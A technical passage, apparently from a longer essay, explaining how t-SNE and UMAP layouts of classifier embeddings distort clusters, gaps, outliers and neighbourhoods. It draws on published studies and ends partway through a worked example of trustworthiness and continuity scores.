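summed over all pairs. This cost treats the two kinds of mistake very differently. Placing near neighbours far apart is expensive, because *p* is large and *q* is small. Placing distant points side by side costs little, because their *p* is close to zero and so is their term in the sum. The only penalty is indirect: the pair adds to *Z*, which slightly lowers *q* for every other pair.

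The software reduces the cost by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each point a small step against the gradient

∂*C*/∂*y*ᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (*p*ᵢⱼ − *q*ᵢⱼ)(*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ)*w*ᵢⱼ.

The pseudocode in the 2008 paper adds the gradient, but descent has to subtract it. Two points attract each other when *p*ᵢⱼ is larger than *q*ᵢⱼ and repel each other when it is smaller. The original version starts from random positions packed tightly around the origin and takes 1,000 steps. For the first 50, it multiplies all the *p*ᵢⱼ by 4, which is called *early exaggeration*. The extra attraction pulls similar points into tight clumps while the clumps still have room to move past one another. Current software typically multiplies by 12 for the first 250 steps.

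Computing the t-SNE gradient exactly means comparing every pair of points at every step, which is too slow for large datasets. *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms* (Van der Maaten, 2014) approximates the gradient for *n* points in time proportional to *n* log *n*, which made it possible to plot millions of points.

The final distance between two neighbours depends on how crowded their part of the picture is, as well as on their own affinity. On the full MNIST dataset, Böhm and colleagues found that *Z* ended up at about 100*n*. Since *w* is at most 1, no *q*ᵢⱼ could exceed 1/(100*n*). But at perplexity 30, a typical near neighbour has an affinity of roughly 1/(30*n*). Such a pair attracts at any distance, and only repulsion from other points stops the two from meeting.

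### UMAP's graph of neighbours

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology and category theory, but the calculation itself is a matter of building a graph and laying it out. For each point, UMAP finds the *k* nearest neighbours, where *k* is the setting called `n_neighbors`, usually 15. It then gives each neighbour a weight,

*v*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−(*d*(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ),

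where *d* is the distance between the two embeddings and ρᵢ is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour. UMAP chooses σᵢ so that the weights of the *k* neighbours add up to log₂ *k*. Every other point gets a weight of zero.

For the same three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, with *k* = 3, ρᵢ is 1 and the weights must add up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585. This gives σᵢ ≈ 1.133 and weights of 1, 0.414 and 0.171. Because UMAP subtracts ρᵢ, the nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1, however far away it is. Neighbours at 101, 102 and 103 would get the same three weights.

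The subtraction follows from McInnes and colleagues' assumption that the points lie evenly on a curved surface, with no isolated points. Where the points look sparse, UMAP treats the sparseness as a change in the local unit of distance.

UMAP merges the two views of a pair with a *fuzzy union*:

*v*ᵢⱼ = *v*(*j*|*i*) + *v*(*i*|*j*) − *v*(*j*|*i*)*v*(*i*|*j*).

If each weight is the probability that an edge exists, the combined weight is the probability that at least one of two independent edges exists. Weights of 0.414 and 0.8 combine to 0.883. If *i* is not among *j*'s nearest neighbours, the combined weight is still 0.414, so two points are connected even when only one is among the other's nearest neighbours.

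`n_neighbors` works much like perplexity. Small values show fine detail, while large values show broad structure but average out the detail. Small values can also make noise look like structure, as McInnes and colleagues saw when they plotted random points from a solid cube.

The other main setting, `min_dist`, affects the layout in the plane but not the graph. UMAP measures similarity in the plane as *w*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + *a*‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖²ᵇ). It chooses *a* and *b* so that this curve approximates one that stays at 1 up to the distance `min_dist` and decays exponentially after that. A smaller `min_dist` lets neighbours pack more tightly, so how compact the clusters look depends partly on this setting. McInnes and colleagues call `min_dist` "an essentially aesthetic parameter".

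The published cost compares the weights in the graph with the similarities in the plane:

*C* = −Σ [*v*ᵢⱼ log *w*ᵢⱼ + (1 − *v*ᵢⱼ) log(1 − *w*ᵢⱼ)].

This leaves out terms that don't depend on the positions. The first part pulls connected points together. The second pushes pairs apart, with a weight close to 1 for nearly every pair in the dataset.

### What the UMAP software minimises

Calculating the repulsion between every pair of points would be slow, so the UMAP software estimates it from a sample. In each pass over the graph, it picks each edge with a probability equal to the edge's weight and pulls the two ends together. It then uses *negative sampling*, drawing random points, five by default, and pushing one end of the edge away from each.

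The sampling was meant to save time, but it also changes the cost. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, calculated the average effect of these steps. The attraction comes out as published. The weight on the repulsion, however, is

(*d*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ)*m* / 2*n*

instead of 1 − *v*ᵢⱼ, where *m* is the number of random points per edge and *d*ᵢ is the total weight of the edges at point *i*, usually close to log₂ *k*. For 70,000 points and the default settings, this is about 0.00028. The published cost has a weight of almost 1, so the actual repulsion is some 3,600 times weaker.

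With so little repulsion, the strength of an edge hardly affects the best similarity for the pair it connects. The similarity that minimises the actual loss is *v*ᵢⱼ divided by the sum of *v*ᵢⱼ and the repulsion weight. The table shows this value for edges with the three weights from the example, in a dataset of 70,000 points.

| Distance to neighbour | t-SNE affinity | UMAP weight | Similarity that minimises UMAP's actual cost |
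|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.727 | 1 | 0.9997 |
| 2 | 0.236 | 0.414 | 0.9993 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.171 | 0.998 |

The best similarity is almost exactly 1 for all three neighbours and 0 for any pair without an edge, so the weights UMAP calculates from each neighbour's closeness have almost no effect on the layout. Damrich and Hamprecht confirmed this on data from individual cells of the roundworm *C. elegans*. When they reversed the weights, so that each point's furthest neighbour counted most and its nearest counted least, the layout looked much the same, and if anything slightly better.

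They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring, which were already two-dimensional and needed no reduction, and started it from the points' original positions. UMAP still shrank the width of the ring almost to a line. Minimizing the published loss function can't explain this layout, because the loss was about 70,200 for UMAP's result but only about 63,000 for a layout with all the points infinitely far apart, which would show nothing about the data.

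No cost function exactly matches the standard UMAP software, because the software moves only one point in each pair when it applies repulsion. Damrich and Hamprecht's formula assumes that both points move. When they changed the software to move both, the layouts stayed qualitatively the same.

Böhm and colleagues wrote a version of UMAP that minimises the published loss function in full, and its layouts were worse than standard UMAP's because repulsion dominated them. Standard UMAP's departure from that loss therefore doesn't make its layouts bad, but it does mean that the topological theory behind UMAP is weak evidence that a particular layout is faithful.

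The weight on UMAP's repulsion is proportional to 1/*n*, so it is ten times larger for a plot of 7,000 test images than for one of 70,000 at the same settings. A difference in compactness between two UMAP plots may therefore come from the number of points alone. Unlike UMAP's software, t-SNE's minimises a close approximation of its published objective once early exaggeration ends.

### The attraction-repulsion spectrum

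t-SNE and UMAP look like quite different methods on paper, but most of the difference between their layouts comes down to the balance between attraction and repulsion. Böhm and colleagues showed this by leaving t-SNE's exaggeration switched on at various strengths for the whole run. They applied it to the pixels of the MNIST images and measured what share of each image's 15 nearest neighbours remained among its 15 nearest in the plane.

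| Exaggeration factor | Method with a similar layout | Neighbours kept | What the layout looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard t-SNE | 34% | Ten clusters with little white space |
| 4 | UMAP | 12% | Smaller clusters, much more white space; 4, 7 and 9 form one group, and 3, 5 and 8 another |
| 30 | ForceAtlas2 | 6% | All clusters connected |

ForceAtlas2 is a method for drawing networks that biologists also use for cell data. At still higher factors, the layout approaches that of Laplacian eigenmaps, an older method that computes positions from the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the graph. UMAP kept about as many neighbours as t-SNE did at a factor of 4. So the layout with cleaner gaps kept only about a third as many neighbours as the one with hardly any gaps.

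The benefit of more attraction is that it can show how clusters are connected, as Böhm and colleagues illustrated with artificial data. They generated a chain of 20 groups of points in 50 dimensions. To isolate the effect of the loss function, they used a random start and no early exaggeration. Standard t-SNE showed 20 clear clusters but lost the chain. With attraction multiplied by 30, the chain was visible but the clusters almost disappeared.

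*From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) explains why UMAP's layouts differ from t-SNE's. t-SNE divides each similarity by *Z*, which it recalculates as the points move. The paper proves that UMAP's negative sampling amounts to dividing by a fixed constant instead, equal to the number of pairs divided by *m*. For MNIST, this constant is about 490 million, while *Z* in t-SNE ends at about 7 million. Connected points have to move much closer together to reach such a large total.

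Damrich and colleagues could move smoothly from t-SNE to UMAP and beyond by changing the constant. As it grew, clusters became tighter and the gaps between them clearer, until the clusters began to merge. At very small values, the clusters overlapped, with almost no separation. The data stayed the same throughout, so the amount of white space between two classes in a plot depends heavily on a constant that most users never see. Damrich and colleagues recommend looking at several layouts along this spectrum to avoid reading too much into any one. The 2025 review by de Bodt and colleagues likewise presents the strength of attraction as the main difference between t-SNE and UMAP.

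### Starting positions and random seeds

Both methods can produce many different layouts because their loss functions have many local minima. t-SNE with a random start can produce a different layout on every run. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality of the result varied little between runs, but layouts of similar quality can place clusters differently, since two clusters with no affinity between them can swap places with almost no change in the loss.

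UMAP usually starts from a layout computed with Laplacian eigenmaps. The final layout still varies from run to run, because UMAP finds neighbours approximately and picks edges and repelling points at random. McInnes and colleagues compared layouts of subsamples with a layout of the full dataset, using a million measurements of blood cells. UMAP's layout of 5% of the data matched its full layout more closely than t-SNE's layout of any subsample they tried matched t-SNE's full layout.

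Much of UMAP's reputation for preserving large-scale structure better than t-SNE may come from its starting positions. Damrich and Hamprecht cite work by Kobak and Linderman, who found that t-SNE preserves more large-scale structure when it starts from a similarly informative layout. Many current versions of t-SNE therefore start from PCA. The large-scale arrangement of the clusters can then partly reflect the directions in which the embeddings vary most, which may not be the directions that affect the model's decision.

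Fixing the random seed makes a plot reproducible, but the plot is still only one of many possible layouts. Running several seeds shows which arrangements change from run to run and so are not properties of the embeddings. It doesn't rule out effects of the method itself, which may persist across seeds. UMAP's low repulsion is present in every run, so changing the seed would not restore the width of the ring.

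### What the layouts discard

t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve absolute scale, because they adjust the unit of distance for each point. If every distance in the dataset were ten times larger, t-SNE's affinities and UMAP's weights would not change.

**Density.** Both methods make this adjustment separately in each region, so a tight group and a loose one with the same number of points can take up similar areas. Narayan and colleagues, cited by Damrich and Hamprecht, observed that UMAP spreads out dense regions and contracts sparse ones, and proposed an extra term in the loss function to correct this. A cluster's area in a t-SNE or UMAP plot is therefore poor evidence of how far neural collapse has gone.

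**Distances between separate groups.** Once two groups are so far apart that no point has a near neighbour in the other group, moving them further apart doesn't change the graph. De Bodt and colleagues therefore warn that distances between clusters in these plots don't indicate how far apart the clusters are in the original data.

In the original three-coordinate example, both methods would mix the two predicted classes together, as PCA does. If the network multiplies *s* by 1,000, each point's near neighbours all belong to its own class. Multiplying by 1,000,000 would give exactly the same neighbours and weights, so both methods would show that the classes are separate but not how far apart they are.

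### How PCA differs

PCA finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, and then the direction at right angles to it that holds the most remaining variance. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are vectors of length 1 in these directions and *m̄* is the average embedding, an input's position is

*y* = (*u*₁ · (*z* − *m̄*), *u*₂ · (*z* − *m̄*)).

PCA computes every position with the same formula, without a random start or a separate adjustment for each point. Its axes have a meaning, and software can report how much of the variance each one covers. The formula can also place a new input without moving any other point. Standard t-SNE and UMAP produce only a list of positions, so adding a new input requires a new run or an approximation. Some versions avoid this by training a neural network to calculate positions from embeddings.

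PCA also can't exaggerate the gap between two classes. It drops directions but never stretches any, so two points are never further apart in the plot than in the embedding space. But classes that overlap in the plot may be far apart along a direction that PCA dropped.

How serious this is depends on the data. De Bodt and colleagues found that two PCA directions covered 49.1% of the variance in a set of mouse brain cells, but only 6.6% in text vectors of 485,900 paragraphs from Simple English Wikipedia. The PCA plot of the paragraphs was a blur, while t-SNE and UMAP showed clusters that matched topics such as video games and mathematics. The neighbour-based methods were clearly more useful there for finding groups to investigate.

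### No step uses the readout

None of the formulas for t-SNE, UMAP or PCA contains the readout's weights, the class scores or the predictions.

De Bodt and colleagues describe supervised variants of the standard methods that use class labels to place the points, but these labels are not the model's own decisions. UMAP also accepts distances other than Euclidean, including one derived from a classifier.

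With PCA, a researcher can at least check afterwards how the picture relates to a linear readout. The two axes are directions in the embedding space, and so is the difference vector *w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ that decides between classes *i* and *j*. The share of its squared length that lies in the plotted plane is

[(*u*₁ · (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ))² + (*u*₂ · (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ))²] / ‖*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ‖².

If this is zero, moving an embedding within the plotted plane can't change which of the two classes scores higher. In the original three-coordinate example, it is nearly zero. You can't do this calculation for a t-SNE or UMAP plot, because its axes don't correspond to fixed directions in the embedding space.

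## Clusters, gaps and outliers that the layout invents or hides

t-SNE and UMAP ignore the readout, so their layouts can at best show how the embeddings are arranged. People read these plots mainly for clusters, the gaps between them, and outliers. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove that you can't always infer from a t-SNE plot how strongly the data are clustered or how extreme an outlier is. In some of their experiments, you couldn't even tell from the plot whether clusters or outliers existed.

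### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Most of their results about clusters follow from one property of t-SNE's affinities. Suppose we add the same constant *C* to the squared distance between every pair of embeddings. Each term in the formula for *p*(*j*|*i*) becomes

exp(−(‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖² + *C*) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−*C* / 2σᵢ²) · exp(−‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²).

The factor exp(−*C* / 2σᵢ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the affinities at any given bandwidth stay the same. The perplexity search therefore selects the same bandwidth, and t-SNE minimises the same cost, with the same solutions. Lee and Verleysen investigated this *additive invariance* in 2011.

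The data can change a lot while the plot stays the same. Suppose two classes are 1.73 apart along one shared axis, and each input also has its own axis at right angles to all the others. If each input moves 0.71 along its own axis, the squared distance is 1 between inputs of the same class and 4 between inputs of different classes. If each input moves 7.11 instead, both squared distances grow by 100.

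The silhouette score measures how well separated the classes are. For each point, it compares the average distance *a* to the point's own class with the average distance *b* to the nearest other class, as (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). It ranges from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean the classes are barely separated.

| | Original data | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a class | 1 | 101 |
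| Squared distance between classes | 4 | 104 |
| Distance within a class | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between classes | 2 | 10.20 |
| Silhouette score | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| t-SNE solutions | the same | the same |

In the second dataset, all points are almost equally far apart, but t-SNE can draw the same two islands for both.

Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset divided into groups, there are "impostor" datasets with the same t-SNE solutions at every perplexity but an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's silhouette score, a measure of cluster separation. Even a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1. Equivalent results hold for two other common measures, the Calinski-Harabasz and Dunn indices.

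They also built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers. The clusters in the impostor were far less distinct, but the two t-SNE plots were hard to tell apart. The impostor kept the order of all the distances between cells, so every cell had the same nearest neighbours as before. The plot therefore showed correctly which cells were closest, but not how much closer they were than the rest.

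An exact impostor can need almost as many dimensions as there are points, and most embeddings have fewer, but a similar effect still occurs in fewer dimensions. When Bergam and colleagues drew points from two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances between points became more alike as the dimensions increased, while the t-SNE plots looked much the same. Many analysts run PCA before t-SNE, which breaks the exact invariance, but data with very different silhouette scores still produced similar plots.

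UMAP behaves almost the same way. Its layout depends almost entirely on each point's nearest neighbours, which stay the same when a constant is added to every squared distance because the order of the distances doesn't change. The UMAP plots of the real cells and the impostor dataset showed the same clusters in different positions.

### What a wide gap suggests about a classifier

Suppose a readout uses only the shared axis in the example and puts its decision boundary halfway between the classes. It classifies every input correctly in both datasets, and every embedding lies 0.87 from the boundary. In the second dataset, an embedding's prediction can be flipped by a shift of less than a tenth of the distance between two inputs of the same class. Someone who saw two clusters with a wide gap between them might conclude that only a large change could flip it.

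The silhouette falls almost to zero while this classifier's accuracy stays perfect, so it isn't a better guide to the classifier than the t-SNE plot. Here the plot reflects the model's decision more closely than the distances do, because the inputs' own axes lie in the readout's null space and t-SNE in effect ignores them. Bergam and colleagues accept that additive invariance may be useful in this way, since random noise spread over many directions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance.

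However, t-SNE ignores this variation because it adds about the same distance to every pair of points, and would ignore it even if the model used it. In the three-coordinate example, *a* and *b* are also irrelevant to the decision, but t-SNE arranges the plot by them because they add much more distance to some pairs of points than to others.

### Similar data, different plots

Additive invariance also makes t-SNE unstable. If you shrink any dataset and then add 1 to every squared distance, all the squared distances end up close to 1, but the t-SNE solutions don't change. Every plot that t-SNE can produce can therefore come from a dataset whose points are almost equally far apart. So any two t-SNE plots with the same number of points, however different, could have come from two datasets with nearly identical distances.

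Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by at most about 1%. Different changes produced very different t-SNE plots. UMAP was also very unstable on the same data.

They chose these changes deliberately, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary noise will rearrange every plot. Plots of data with strong differences between near and far neighbours should be much more stable. But distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, and then small differences determine the whole layout.

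Plots of the same layer before and after further training can show the classes in a completely new arrangement even when the distances between embeddings have hardly changed. A new arrangement is therefore not enough to show that the model now groups its inputs differently. The two plots may also look the same although the embeddings have moved much closer to the decision boundary relative to their distances from one another.

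### How one added point can hide two clusters

Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE showed two clear clusters, but when they added one point at the average of all the others and reran it, the clusters disappeared. The same happened with larger samples of up to 5,000 points. Adding the point hardly changed a PCA plot.

If *n* points are all at a squared distance of 1 from each other, their average is at a squared distance of 1/2 − 1/(2*n*) from each of them, so it is closer to each point than any of the others are. The 400 sampled points, which lie in a space with many dimensions, are roughly equidistant from each other, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of most of them.

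t-SNE gives the nearest neighbour a large share of the affinity when all the others are much further away. Suppose that the other 199 points in a cluster are equally far from a given point and that the other cluster is too far away to matter. At a perplexity of 30, the added point then takes about 49% of the given point's affinity, and each member of its own cluster gets about 0.3%. Almost half of the affinity at every point now favours the same centre, so the two clusters no longer separate.

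When t-SNE's perplexity is 1, the lowest possible setting, adding a single point to a dataset can make the original structure impossible to recover from the plot. Bergam and colleagues constructed one dataset whose silhouette score was 0 however it was divided, and another that scored about 0.42 when divided into two equal groups. After they added one suitable point to each, t-SNE had exactly the same solutions for both.

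A single added point affected UMAP less, although several could still change the shape of the clusters considerably. This is probably because UMAP connects each point to about 15 neighbours and gives the connections almost equal weight, so one added point can account for only one of a point's connections, however close it is.

In a test on real text, Bergam and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa to turn 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into embeddings of 1,024 numbers each. They then added 220 points near the middle of the data, each an average of articles and cluster centres. This halved the silhouette score of the original articles in the t-SNE plot.

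Adding points to a plot changes neither the model nor the other embeddings, so a readout that separated the classes before still does, though someone who saw only the disrupted plot might conclude that the model couldn't tell them apart. Disrupting the BBC plot took added points equal in number to about 10% of the dataset, all placed on purpose. The experiments don't show how common such central points are in ordinary embeddings, so it's less clear how often this happens by accident.

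### Outliers that join the crowd

A t-SNE plot can hide points that lie very far from all the others. When Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 distant outliers to the BBC articles, the clusters in the plot stayed intact, but the outliers no longer looked like outliers.

An outlier number measures how extreme an outlier is. It is the width of the widest empty strip that can separate the outlier from the rest of the data, divided by the diameter of the rest (or by 1 if that diameter is less than 1). In any layout where t-SNE can come to rest, this number is provably at most 3.266 plus a term that shrinks to zero as the number of points grows, whatever the input dataset or perplexity.

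t-SNE limits how far an outlier can be from the other points in the plot, because it gives each of the *n* points a total affinity of at least 1/(2*n*). A point placed very far away would have a total similarity below this minimum, so attraction would outweigh repulsion and pull it back towards the others.

An outlier at the limit would be easy to see, since the empty strip would be more than three times as wide as the rest of the plot. But in practice t-SNE rarely reached even 0.2, and it sometimes placed outliers in the middle of the other points. PCA roughly preserved the outlier number, but when there were many outliers, the plot mostly showed them and not the clusters.

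Bergam and colleagues found the same problem in financial data. They plotted 5,050 transactions from a dataset of 284,807. The sample included 50 of the dataset's 492 frauds, each outside the range of the normal transactions. t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them separate. UMAP also hides distant outliers and tends to put them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE often leaves them at the edge.

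When a plot hides outliers, a reader may mistake an unfamiliar input for a typical member of a familiar class. A scan from a faulty machine could appear among healthy scans even if its embedding is far from all of them. The same problem weakens Zhang and colleagues' reading of the unclassified bursts in their UMAP plot as hybrids of known types, because UMAP pulls outliers toward other points and could place a new kind of event among the known ones.

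Jeon and colleagues, who reviewed 136 papers, nevertheless rate t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding outliers. They rely largely on a user study by Xia and colleagues, in which these two methods worked best for this task. Their disagreement with Bergam and colleagues may partly come from different uses of the word "outlier". Jeon and colleagues include tasks such as deciding whether a point belongs to a nearby cluster, while Bergam and colleagues mean points far from all others. The second meaning is the relevant one for detecting unfamiliar inputs to a classifier, and Jeon and colleagues' rating is too generous for that use.

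### What the theorems guarantee

Linderman and Steinerberger, and separately Arora, Hu and Kothari, proved that if the data consist of roughly spherical and sufficiently well-separated clusters, t-SNE will show them. Readers who infer clusters from a plot rely on the converse, that clusters in the plot imply well-separated clusters in the data. The impostor datasets are counterexamples to this converse.

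A plot can also hide clusters that exist in the data. Yang and colleagues, whose work Bergam and colleagues cite, found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning. These datasets didn't meet the conditions of the theorems. A reader of such a plot could wrongly conclude that a network had not learned to distinguish the classes.

A plot can also show the right clusters but the wrong neighbours within them. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) study how many dimensions a layout needs to keep neighbours close and other points apart. They treat the data as a graph whose lines connect neighbours. In the strict version of the problem, every connected pair must be less than some distance *r* apart, and every other pair at least *r* apart.

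Some neighbour graphs can't be drawn in a plane so that two points lie within *r* of each other exactly when they are neighbours. Suppose one point has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other. All six must lie within *r* of the central point, but at least two of them then lie in directions no more than 60° apart, which puts them within *r* of each other. The plot must therefore add a false neighbour or lose a true one. In an extreme case, Bergam and colleagues added a point at the average of their data, and it was the nearest neighbour of most of the 400 others.

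Snoeck and colleagues prove that for almost all graphs, the number of dimensions a layout needs grows at least in proportion to log *n*, where *n* is the number of points, so no fixed number is enough for datasets of every size. This holds even if the layout uses curved or abstract spaces and places some neighbours further apart than some non-neighbours. In ordinary Euclidean space, if all neighbours must be closer together than all non-neighbours, almost all graphs need at least *n*/15 − 1/4 dimensions, or about 66 for 1,000 points.

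The result for "almost all graphs" has limited relevance to real data, because a typical graph of this kind connects each point to about half of the others, not to its 15 nearest neighbours. Snoeck and colleagues also prove that when every point has the same small number of neighbours, the required dimension still grows with the number of points *n*, at a rate of about log *n* / log log *n*. But this bound is loose. For 10,000 points with 15 neighbours each, their formula gives a minimum of only about 1.6 dimensions, which a plane satisfies. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but we still have to measure how many neighbours any particular plot has lost.

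Clear clusters don't generally solve the problem. Snoeck and colleagues studied random graphs with many connections within clusters and fewer between them, and found that the required dimension typically still grew with log *n*. This is compatible with the theorems that support t-SNE, because they concern whole clusters and not the neighbours of individual points.

Losing neighbours matters when someone uses the plot to explain a single prediction. A doctor might look at the points plotted near a misclassified scan to see what the network confused it with. If the layout has replaced most of the scan's true neighbours, the doctor could blame the error on a similarity that doesn't exist in the embeddings.

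### The dispute over single-cell plots

Biologists have argued most about whether these plots are still worth making. They use t-SNE and UMAP to display the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. Chari and Pachter (2023) argue in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that the distortions make such plots counterproductive for exploring data.

One study of single-cell data compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest in the plot. It measured the difference by the Jaccard distance, which is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they share no members. The average was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to sharing fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours. Much of the loss happened before t-SNE or UMAP, when PCA reduced the data to a few dozen dimensions. But leaving out PCA didn't help, and often made the result worse.

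Chari and Pachter also showed how a plot can mislead a comparison between two methods. They used two programs to merge two collections of pancreas cells that laboratories had measured with different techniques. Both programs mixed the collections to a similar degree in the original space, but in the UMAP plots one result looked well mixed and the other looked separate. Someone who used such plots to compare two classifiers trained on scans from two hospitals could wrongly believe that only one classifier treated the hospitals alike.

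In another test, they fitted UMAP to real cell data and then used it to place uniformly random points on the same map. The random points formed a structure like that of the cells. A researcher who adds new inputs to an existing plot could therefore believe that a model recognises them as known classes, when the layout has put them where the old points were.

For their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter trained a network called Picasso to arrange cells on the page in the shape of an elephant, without changing the data. Braun and colleagues had made their elephants by changing a network's activations. Chari and Pachter then measured how well each plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, and sometimes better. They concluded that the shapes in ordinary plots are arbitrary too.

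Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but rejected the conclusion because both scores measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They added measures of what biologists usually want from the plots, such as whether a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the plot belong to the same type. More than 90% did in the t-SNE and UMAP plots, compared with less than 62% in the PCA and elephant plots.

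t-SNE and UMAP kept more than 15% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours in the original data, while PCA and the elephant-shaped layout kept less than 5%. No method reached 40%. Lause and colleagues infer that the false neighbours usually come from nearby in the original data and have the same cell type. By analogy, a plot of a classifier's embeddings may be fairly good evidence of which group an input belongs to, but poor evidence of which specific inputs the network represents most similarly.

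The cell types in these datasets came from clustering the same data, which could favour methods that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusions. Their results make it hard to argue that t-SNE and UMAP plots are as arbitrary as the elephant plot, but do not address Chari and Pachter's evidence on mixing or random points, which Lause and colleagues chose not to discuss.

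Lause and colleagues found that cell types had much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data. They take this as a sign that distances in high dimensions are a poor guide and that preserving them may even be undesirable. Bergam and colleagues would call the same increase exaggeration. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the plots make real groups easier to find but also make them look further apart than they are. A biologist looking for cell types may only need to find the groups, but someone judging how firmly a classifier separates two classes also needs to know how far apart they are, which the plots don't show.

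Chari, Pachter, Lause and colleagues agree that these plots distort distances, that nobody should trust them blindly, and that calculations should use the original data. They disagree about using the plots for exploration, which Lause and colleagues still recommend.

The 2025 review by de Bodt and colleagues takes a similar position to the reply. Its 21 authors include Kobak and UMAP's creator, McInnes, so it isn't a neutral verdict, but its advice is cautious. The review recommends looking at several methods and settings and, when a plot is important to the argument, reporting the share of neighbours preserved. It advises against running further analyses, such as clustering, on the two-dimensional positions. It also acknowledges that researchers still need better ways to check whether a visible cluster exists in the original data.

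The review includes examples of false gaps. In plots of 3,450 human genomes, a child of parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. In plots of cells from developing brain tissue, UMAP and especially t-SNE showed separate clusters, although the cells formed a continuous progression over time. In a plot of a classifier's embeddings, the first error could make a borderline input look typical of its class. The second could suggest that a network sorts inputs into distinct kinds when its embeddings vary gradually, for example with disease severity.

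### Why warnings have not changed practice

Guides published in 2016 and 2019 warned about these problems in t-SNE and UMAP plots, but Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern of misuse when they excluded papers published before each guide. Of the 136 papers, 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. Others justified t-SNE or UMAP by its faithfulness to the data, even for tasks such as comparing distances between clusters, where neither is faithful.

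To find out why, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 people who regularly use such plots. Three had chosen UMAP because they thought reviewers might object to a less familiar method. Others followed advice from colleagues or supervisors, and two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. Four said they knew of no methods beyond these three.

Eight of the 12 had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or looked good, with well-separated classes or clusters. Four had done so without understanding what the settings did. If researchers try many settings and publish the plot with the clearest gaps, those gaps are weaker evidence than gaps in a plot whose settings were chosen in advance. A reader could believe that a network separates its classes cleanly when most of the researchers' plots did not show this.

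Jeon and colleagues then asked eight specialists in dimensionality reduction why the warnings had failed. Some said the literature is hard for beginners, even when surveys summarise it. Five said t-SNE and UMAP have excellent software, while people who want to try another method often struggle to find an implementation that works. Two suggested that people prefer plots with clear clusters, which t-SNE and UMAP tend to produce.

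Jeon and colleagues conducted few interviews, and their count of misuses depends on their own ratings of which method suits which task. The ratings don't account for settings such as perplexity, because almost none of the papers reported them. Even if the count is off, the interviews and the missing justifications both suggest that many people choose these methods by habit.

In a 2025 preprint of the study, Jeon and colleagues somewhat reluctantly proposed letting software choose the method and its settings. In the 2026 version, they recommend automating the repetitive work but leaving the final choice to the analyst, because they argue that people who never make these choices may never learn to recognise a bad plot. Automation could prevent some cherry-picking, but software that judges plots by how well they match the embeddings could still choose one that leaves out the feature that the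 model uses for its decision, as in the three-coordinate example.

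## Scores for how well a projection keeps neighbourhoods

Researchers usually measure how many neighbours a plot has lost by comparing it with the original embeddings. Most of these scores require only the embeddings and the finished plot. Some also need class labels, but none needs the readout.

### Trustworthiness and continuity

The simplest score is the share of each point's *k* nearest neighbours that the plot keeps. It treats all mistakes alike, so with *k* = 10, a false neighbour that was 11th closest in the original space counts as much as one that was 5,000th. Venna and Kaski's *trustworthiness* and *continuity* weight each mistake by its size, measured in ranks, though *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) notes that Euclidean distances give similar results.

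Let *r*(*i*, *j*) be the rank of point *j* when all other points are sorted by their distance from *i* in embedding space, so that the nearest has rank 1. For *n* points,

trustworthiness = 1 − [2 / (*nk*(2*n* − 3*k* − 1))] · Σᵢ Σⱼ (*r*(*i*, *j*) − *k*),

where the inner sum runs over the false neighbours of *i*. These are the points among its *k* nearest in the plot but not in embedding space. Continuity has the same form, but the inner sum runs over the lost neighbours, which are among the *k* nearest in embedding space but not in the plot, and the ranks come from the plot. If *k* is less than half of *n*, the factor in front makes the worst possible result 0. A result with no mistakes scores 1.

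Suppose six embeddings have two coordinates each and lie in two rows 10 units apart. A simple layout drops the second coordinate, which puts all six on a line. The table shows the results for *k* = 1.

| Point | Embedding | Position in layout | True nearest neighbour | Nearest in layout | Rank of false neighbour in embedding space | Rank of lost neighbour in layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
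| A | (0, 0) | 0 | B | D | 3 | 2 |
| B | (2, 0) | 2 | A | E | 3 | 3 |
| C | (5, 0) | 5 | B | F | 3 | 3 |
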